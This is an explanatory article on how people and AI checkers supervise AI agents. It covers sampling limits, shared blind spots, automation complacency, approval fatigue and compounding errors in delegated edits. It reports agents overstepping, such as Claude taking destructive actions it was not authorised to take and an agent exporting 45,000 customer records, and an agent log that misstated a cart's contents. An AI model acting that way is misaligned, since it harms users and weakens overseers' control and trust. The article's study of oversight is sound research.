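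More people at Anthropic are also producing work that they may not be able to judge. Coding sessions by non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. In three or four hours, one sales representative used AI to build a dashboard and a sales-tracking system. The representative can tell whether the dashboard is useful, but a programmer would be more likely to notice if it exposed customer data.

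Anthropic has been hiring proportionally fewer beginners. Junior employees fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. One in five software engineering managers and roughly one in three machine-learning managers reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, which people need to supervise agents. Technical hiring still grew in absolute terms, and the company tripled in size within a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

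These numbers may not hold at every firm, because Anthropic makes the agents and knows them unusually well. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, so the company's culture may explain some of the delegation. The researchers warn that much of what Anthropic does can't be copied across the economy. But the shortage of attention extends beyond Anthropic, since its client companies also complained about how much AI output their people had to check.

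### What a sample can catch

A firm that can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 100,000 claims a month and gets 100 of them wrong, or 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who checks 300 claims has only about a 26% chance of finding even one mistake (1 − 0.999^300). For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 claims, which at five minutes each would take more than six working weeks.

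| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is three divided by the error rate. If the insurer checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 decisions are wrong, but it can't conclude that the rate is as low as 1 in 1,000.

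The sample size needed hardly depends on how much work the system does. If the insurer grew to a million claims a month, about 3,000 checks would still give a 95% chance of finding a mistake. A small team can therefore track the average quality of a very large amount of work by sampling, so the verification gap is less alarming than a comparison of reading hours suggests. But the number of wrong decisions would grow from 100 to 1,000, and the team would still find only about three of them in its sample.

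How useful those three are depends on why the system made the mistakes. If they are unrelated slips, the insurer can correct only those three claims, and the other mistakes will remain. If the system is applying an outdated rule about flood damage, one example may be enough to find the rule, fix it and search for every other claim it affected. AI systems and other software often repeat the same mistake, so a sample can be useful even if it finds only a few faults.

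Knowing where mistakes are likely also helps. If half of the 100 wrong decisions are among the 2,000 largest claims, then 1 in 40 of those claims is wrong, and a sample of 300 from that group is almost certain to include a mistake. Checking all 2,000 would take less time than checking the random sample of 3,000 and could find 50 wrong decisions instead of about three. The insurer should still check some claims at random, because otherwise it would miss mistakes in the claims it thought were safe.

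All these calculations assume that a reviewer recognises a mistake on seeing it. A reviewer who misses a quarter of mistakes would need about 4,000 checks instead of 3,000. No number of checks today will find a mistake that only becomes visible years later, for example if the insurer priced a long-term risk badly.

### AI systems that check AI systems

An AI checker could read all 100,000 claims without getting tired. It can be useful even if it is the same model that made the decisions, because checking a decision against the policy is often easier than making it, and a second attempt may not repeat a random slip. Anthropic's employees already set up some agents to review other agents' output.

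Adding more AI checkers helps less if they all miss the same things, as they may. Suppose each checker catches 80 of 100 wrong decisions. If their mistakes are independent, each added checker will catch 80% of what the earlier ones missed. But suppose none of them can recognise 10 of the wrong decisions, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated rule. Each checker can still catch 80 of the other 90, but those 10 will be missed however many checkers are added.

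| Number of AI checkers | Wrong decisions left if checkers are independent | Wrong decisions left if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 11.1 |
| Three | 0.8 | 10.1 |

Each checker can catch the same number of mistakes on its own whether or not the checkers share a blind spot, so the insurer has to compare which mistakes they miss. It could plant some wrong decisions among the claims and see whether the same ones get past every checker, though this only works for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

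Catalini and colleagues argue that AI verification creates false confidence because an AI system and its AI auditor share the same assumptions, so the system in effect certifies itself. The table supports a milder conclusion. Even with the blind spot, three checkers removed about 90 of the 100 wrong decisions, which is worthwhile if they cost little to run. The false confidence would come from multiplying the error rates as if the checkers were independent and expecting fewer than one wrong decision to remain.

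A firm can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different evidence. If the first system approved a car repair from the customer's claim form, a second system that reads the same form may well accept the same false statement. One that compares the payment with the garage's records might catch it. Using models from different developers may help less, since they are trained on much of the same text. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute has found that the most advanced AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

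AI checkers also make it harder for people to measure the remaining mistakes. If 10 of 100,000 claims are decided wrongly, the error rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a person would have to check about 30,000 claims to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. A full-time reviewer who spent five minutes on each claim would come across a mistake about once every five months, and few people can read carefully for that long when everything they see is correct.

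## How supervisors come to approve without looking

A claims reviewer who finds one mistake in five months has little reason to expect one in the next file. Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone used AI to decide claims. They found that people with full authority to stop a system can still fail to notice when it needs stopping.

### The ironies of automation

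In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers often automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, then relied on people to watch the computer and take over if it failed.

Attention is one weak point in this arrangement. Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A classic way to keep operators alert was to make them write readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

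Operators who only watch an automated plant also know less about what it is doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer lacks that feel and is out of practice, just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

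Even an alert operator may face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have nothing to check the computer against. If a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental evidence on two related effects. Automation complacency is the decline in a supervisor's attention when an automated system is usually right. A complacent pilot, for example, doesn't look at the altimeter. Complacency appears when other work competes for people's attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as when a pilot reads the altimeter but believes the autopilot instead.

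Complacency can begin with a sensible choice to check less, because checking is worth less when a system rarely makes mistakes. Supervisors therefore watch the most reliable systems least, and are least ready for the few failures that remain.

Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and an attentive supervisor catches 8 of them, so 2 reach customers. A new version makes only 2 mistakes, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees one, becomes complacent and catches just 30% of them, so an average of 1.4 reach customers. The system makes 80% fewer mistakes, yet only 30% fewer reach customers. This is still an improvement, but complacency makes things worse overall when designers rely on the supervisor's attention and remove other safeguards.

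### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

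The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and each time it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking by one second, which gave false alarms time to clear and the operator time to take over. But the operator was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it.

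The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The operator looked down for nearly a third of the final trip, once for 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. The show was already playing when the trip began, so the distraction was present from the start rather than setting in after half an hour. The NTSB called it a typical effect of automation complacency and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

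Streaming a show at the wheel also clearly broke Uber's rules, and complacency doesn't excuse it. But Uber had come to depend on the operator's attention while doing little to maintain it. About five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its test cars. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its braking system avoided the collision in 17. Each test car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

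### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also turn on full auto-approval, which lets it work without asking.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

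Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure doesn't prove that this happens, because a user who reads every prompt carefully would also approve 93% of them if 7% of the proposed actions were unwanted.

There is some direct evidence that people don't read permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before testing a new permission system on them. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it may not reflect trust in the agent.

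Careful reading doesn't always help, because a prompt may request permission to run a set-up script without showing what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

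Developers have responded by having AI handle some approvals. Anthropic's auto mode sends riskier actions to a separate model, which checks whether the user has authorised them. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, for example by doing something destructive that the user's vague request didn't cover. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every prompt, but arguably worse for those who check each action carefully.

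Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has a similar automated reviewer. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and users get interrupted in only about 7% of chats. People may read each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them, but if almost everything they are asked to approve turns out to be fine, they may still approve it without looking.

### What people miss when they do look

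People also miss mistakes when they are trying to find them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that can use a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology firm gave it three tasks at once. They could read its log, watch its screen and take over whenever they liked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were:

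| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the agent's log showed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers later built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but barely improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each study had only 12 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

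In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

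The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, but an error can have this effect only if the supervisor notices it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

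Experts can also give up a correct answer because an AI system disagrees. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's advice and could revise their estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The rate must be higher when the advice is wrong, because the 560 assessments include those in which it was right. Time pressure made the resulting estimates worse but didn't make the bias more frequent.

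Human reviewers can still be useful. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three experiments run by a person and several AI agents. In the three experiments, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching an error made by another team member. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical sense. A supervisor who catches a small share of the mistakes may still be worth having if the agents would miss those mistakes.

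### Eroding or changing?

The rise in auto-approval could mean that supervision is eroding, as it did at Uber. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work because they can't reliably catch errors by reviewing the output alone. On this view, someone who lets an agent run and checks only the result is skipping an important part of supervision.

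Anthropic thinks that experienced users are instead moving from approving each step to intervening when it matters. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and most steps are harmless. Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such a question can work like one of Bainbridge's alarms if the agent asks it at the right time.

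However, the increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer supervision than it seems. Users who approve actions one at a time can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but after switching to auto-approval, they can stop it only by interrupting, so we would expect interruptions to rise even if people watched no more closely than before. Interruptions may also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks. And 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which may have little to do with checking its work.

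In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Intervening when it matters also requires the kind of attention that people find hardest to maintain. A permission prompt at least alerts the user to a decision, but a user who relies on interrupting has to notice the problem unaided, as the operator in Uber's self-driving test car had to.

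Supervisors also need time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, describes one at a financial services firm, where a request that looked like routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records. The agent didn't need approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. In 17 of 42 incidents in which intervention failed, the agent's actions or their effects continued after users tried to stop them.

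How often people interrupt can't settle whether supervision is eroding. Suppose two users each supervise 1,000 turns, 50 of which contain a serious mistake, and each interrupts 90 times. One of them stops 40 of the 50 bad turns. The other interrupts whenever the agent seems slow, and stops four or five of the bad turns by chance. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but only one is supervising well. Better measurements would distinguish them:

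| What to measure | If supervision is eroding | If people intervene when it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious mistakes that users catch | Falls as they gain experience | Holds steady or rises |
| Which turns they interrupt | Little relation to mistakes | Mostly turns that are going wrong |
| When they interrupt | Often after the damage | Usually before an irreversible action |
| What they auto-approve | Almost everything | Mainly work that is low-risk or easy to undo |

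Developers already record interruptions, but they have a harder time knowing which turns went wrong. As with AI checkers, a firm could plant known mistakes in a test environment and count how many its staff catch. It would have to do this sparingly, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if somebody artificially raises its failure rate.

For now, Anthropic's interpretation is most plausible for experienced programmers, because tests expose many of their agents' mistakes. It is less convincing for work such as legal drafting, where a mistake can stay hidden.

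### Who takes the blame

When an automated system causes harm, the person supervising it can get blamed for things they could barely control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed or managed it.

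One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room didn't directly display the water level they needed, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

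Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the automation handed much of its control back to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. The crew stalled the plane and failed to recover. News reports concentrated on their confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but objects that computers have taken over much of the control while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

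The Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s were an exception to this pattern. A software error caused the radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. Investigators also had months to trace the fault before the public heard about it.

The Tempe crash fits the concept only in part, because the operator could probably have prevented it by watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), but prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide (ABC15). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and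 the judge imposed three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

Permission prompts could put ordinary users of AI agents in a similar position. If an employee approves a command without being shown which files it will delete, the log will record the approval, but not that the prompt left out information they needed or that it was their two-hundredth prompt that day.

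## How small errors add up over many delegated steps

When a supervisor approves work without reading it, any mistake stays in the work and later steps build on it. If an AI system enters a wrong part number in the manufacturer's catalogue in January, the firm may still be ordering the wrong part in June. Work can drift like this even if the system's goal never changes, because rare or small mistakes add up.

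### When every step has to work

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a job can get before its chance of success falls to some level s:

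> longest job = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 34-step job. At 99%, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. A seemingly tiny improvement on single-step tests can therefore double the length of job an agent can handle. But an even chance is too low for most work, and at 99% per step the agent can do only about 10 steps with 90% reliability.

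The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the job and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents break both assumptions.

### Errors that cancel and errors that pile up

In many jobs, a mistake makes the result slightly worse without ruining it. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing system keeps a running count of the bolts in stock, adding deliveries and subtracting what the production line uses. Each day it miscounts by about 10 bolts and is as likely to count too many as too few. Some of these errors cancel, so after n days the count is typically off by 10 × √n bolts. This is because the variances of independent errors add, and the typical error is the square root of their sum.

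The system also fails to record one bolt a day that rolls under a machine. These errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and after n days they add up to n bolts.

| Days without a stocktake | Typical random error | One-sided error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bolts | 1 bolt |
| 25 | 50 bolts | 25 bolts |
| 100 | 100 bolts | 100 bolts |
| 400 | 200 bolts | 400 bolts |

In general, over n steps, random errors of size s grow as s × √n, while one-sided errors of size b grow as b × n. The one-sided error overtakes the random one after (s ÷ b)² steps, which is 100 days here. Before then it is very hard to detect, because even the average miscount from 100 separate days would be off by about one bolt through chance alone, which is as large as the bias.

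AI systems seem especially prone to one-sided errors, since a model tends to apply the same habit every time. A bad proxy, such as a target that rewards cheap parts, also pushes errors in one direction. Speed makes one-sided errors worse relative to random ones. If a faster system takes ten times as many steps between yearly audits, the total random error roughly triples, but the total one-sided error grows tenfold.

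### How often to check

A stocktake resets the error because somebody counts the bolts and enters the true number. If the firm does this every 25 days, the random error will typically reach about 50 bolts and the one-sided error 25, however many years the system runs. If each step adds a random error of typical size s and a one-sided error of b, a check every k steps limits the accumulated errors to about s × √k and b × k.

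The best interval between stocktakes depends on what each one costs. Say a stocktake costs $80, and each bolt of error costs the firm 10 cents a day in rushed orders or idle stock. If the firm does a stocktake every k days and the bias adds one bolt of error a day, the count is off by k ÷ 2 bolts on average, ignoring random errors. The firm then pays 80 ÷ k dollars a day for stocktakes and 0.05 × k dollars a day for errors. The total is lowest at 40 days, when each part costs $2 a day. If stocktakes became four times as expensive, the best interval would only double. But to work this out, the firm has to know the size of the bias, which it can learn only by doing stocktakes.

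Checks can also miss errors. If each stocktake has a one-in-four chance of missing the problem, the average gap between successful stocktakes rises from 25 days to 33. After a successful stocktake, there is about a one-in-16 chance that the next two will both fail and the error will grow for at least 75 days. The firm can usually tolerate that, but it has a much bigger problem if the stocktaker only compares today's figure with yesterday's. A difference of one bolt will pass every time, so the count can drift without limit even though somebody checks it daily.

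When a single failure would ruin a job, a check helps if the agent redoes the faulty part. For example, an agent might do a job of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, with a check after every 10. Whenever a check finds a fault, the agent repeats those 10 steps until they pass.

| Share of faulty batches the check catches | Chance that the whole job is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
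| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 100% |

The quality of the check matters more here than its frequency. With a check that catches three-quarters of faulty batches, the job succeeds 78% of the time if the check follows every step and 70% if it comes only at the end. Frequent checks mainly reduce rework. The agent takes about 101 steps on average when checked after every step and 191 when checked only at the end. But these figures assume that a checker is as good at finding a fault in 100 steps as in one, which is optimistic for a human.

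### The document experiment

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, an April 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville, measured how much damage builds up when an AI model edits a document many times and nobody checks it. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

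Each editing task is paired with one that reverses it. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges those files into a single ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without hiring experts to judge each edit. They ran ten of these round trips in a row on each document, or 20 edits. For each edit, the model started a new session, received the current files and some related documents it didn't need, and wrote out the new files without using tools.

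For each domain, the researchers wrote a program to compare the final document with the original. In the recipe program, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. A model loses nothing for writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, but it loses a lot for changing the amount to 800 g. A score of 75% therefore means that the document's meaning is considerably damaged, though a quarter of the words aren't necessarily missing.

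All 19 models damaged the documents. The average score after 20 edits was about 50%, and the best three averaged about 75%. The last column below shows the score each model would have had if it had lost the same share of the document in every round trip as in the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
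| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | Under 0.1% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have missed most of the difference.

Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of it, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better with repetitive, structured files than with ordinary prose. The experiment didn't include running tests on the Python code, so Python's advantage probably comes from training, where developers can easily reward correct code.

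The researchers gave four GPT models a basic harness, the software that lets a model take many actions in a row, with tools for reading files, writing them and running code. All four models did worse, by about 6 points on average, though GPT 5.4 fell only from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools let a model change one line instead of rewriting a whole file, but the models still wrote out files themselves more often than they edited them with code. They also had to read two to five times as much text as before. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that the same model can often complete longer tasks in a better harness, so this result is weak evidence about the best commercial agents.

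Scores fell further on longer documents. In a test on five domains, GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 59.9% for documents ten times as long. Laban and colleagues describe this effect as snowballing, because each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. But this reduction grew only fivefold over ten times as many round trips. Unneeded documents also lowered GPT 5.4's final score, which would have been 77.8% without them instead of 71.5%.

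The researchers extended some runs to 50 round trips. GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% and GPT 4.1 to 33.3%, and neither levelled off. The decline did slow, however, with scores falling two to three times as much in the first half of the extended run as in the second.

### Why the damage slowed down

The main experiment shows the same slowdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13.4 points in its first five round trips and 5.7 in the next five. All 19 models finished with higher scores than a constant rate of loss would predict. Errors accumulated, but the average loss per round trip did not grow as it would if each error made the next ones much worse.

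One likely reason is that the average mixes easy documents with hard ones. Suppose three-quarters of the documents never lose anything, while the rest keep 87.2% of their content in each round trip. The average score would be 96.8% after one round trip and 81% after ten, almost exactly Gemini's result, although no document's rate of loss changed. The hard documents lose most of their content early, so the average falls more slowly in later round trips.

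A common measure of AI progress, from the model evaluation organisation METR, plots how often an agent completes a task against how long the task takes a person. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, because a mixture of tasks with different but constant failure rates can produce the same shape. Several analysts had drawn that conclusion from the curves.

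Repeating each task can help show whether an agent fails by chance or because some tasks are harder for it than others. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. If every task is a coin flip, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, both attempts will succeed half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Differences between tasks therefore seem to matter a great deal. Zhao's own analysis finds some evidence against a falling failure rate in five frontier models, but it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

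If the same kinds of document keep failing, a firm can concentrate its checks on those documents, as the insurer could with its largest claims, or have people handle them.

Another reason for the slowdown is that most documents in DELEGATE-52 had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier edits. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% when it repeated one edit ten times, but only 67% when the edits varied. A document that gets a new kind of edit every week might therefore degrade more than the main results suggest.

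Most round trips do little harm, but an occasional one ruins part of the document, a pattern hidden by the smooth averages. In 38% of Gemini's runs, at least one round trip lost 10 points or more, and these large failures caused 86% of its total loss. For the other models, large failures caused between 81% and 97% of the loss.

Rare large failures are easier for a reviewer to deal with than slow decay. Gemini's smaller losses added up to only about 3 points per run, so catching every large failure and succeeding on a second attempt would have prevented most of the damage. But these failures can be hard to see, because the best models mostly alter content, whereas weaker models mostly delete it, which makes a document visibly shorter. An AI checker may miss the changes too. When GPT 5.4 compared original and damaged documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of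 the variation in the scores.

In real work, the checker also can't find errors just by comparing the new document with the old one, because the edit was supposed to change it. A firm can still check what should have stayed the same, such as the total of a ledger after a model splits it by type of expense. The software engineer Danjou, in *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation*, recommends combining several kinds of check, since a dose that changes from 5 mg to 50 mg can pass an automated check of the file's format.

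### How far the results apply

The method works only for edits that a model can reverse, so it can't test requests such as "make this report more persuasive". Because the score covers a whole round trip, it can't show whether the first edit or its reverse did the damage, and a poor first edit can score well if it is easy to undo. In about one edit in six, the models carried out only part of the instruction. Incomplete edits are usually easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' ability.

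In other ways the experiment is harsher than ordinary use. Few people ask for 20 major edits without looking at the document, and a user who noticed a missing page would ask the model to restore it. The experiment included no such requests. Half of the edits also exist only to undo the previous one, although merging files is as real a task as splitting them.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a reply to the public discussion of the paper, calls the benchmark a stress test. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34%, but under 1% for Python. It also stresses that the study didn't measure whether users got what they wanted, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. The last claim is plausible, but the study didn't test any such system.

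The tested models are also getting old, and there don't seem to be any published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the paper. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, and OpenAI released the tested versions just 16 months apart. Today's best models probably do less damage than the table suggests, but finding out how much less would require running the test again.

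### When a system recovers from its mistakes

The formula p^n assumes that an agent can never recover from a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent goes wrong on 1% of its steps but, after a mistake, has some chance of recovering at each later step.

| Chance of recovering, per step | On track after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
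| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

If an agent can sometimes recover from its errors, its chance of being on track levels off instead of falling to zero. It settles at r ÷ (r + e), where r is the chance of recovering at each step and e is the chance of going wrong. A modest ability to recover can therefore matter more in a long job than a large cut in the error rate. Recovery doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a fraudster. If one step in a thousand does irreversible harm, an agent has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without causing any.

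Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words paired with numbers. Each turn named another word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model tested made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The researchers then planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model became, and this happened with larger models too.

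Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. These models date from 2025, so the figures are out of date, but the result suggests that better training can remove one cause of compounding errors.

Studies disagree about how agents' error rates change on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents don't make more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, and that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake. Both could be right if an early mistake makes later steps wrong too, which would lower accuracy without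 any new mistakes.

Some results are worse than p^n predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The model must have been more likely to make its first error on the longer tasks. The paper suggests that the model persists in an error once it has made one, but this can't explain the shortfall because the formula already assumes that one error ruins the task. The study's other results also suggest that first errors were more likely on longer tasks. Another model, DeepSeek V3, failed before finishing the first part of a task in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones, so the long tasks may have been harder from the start.

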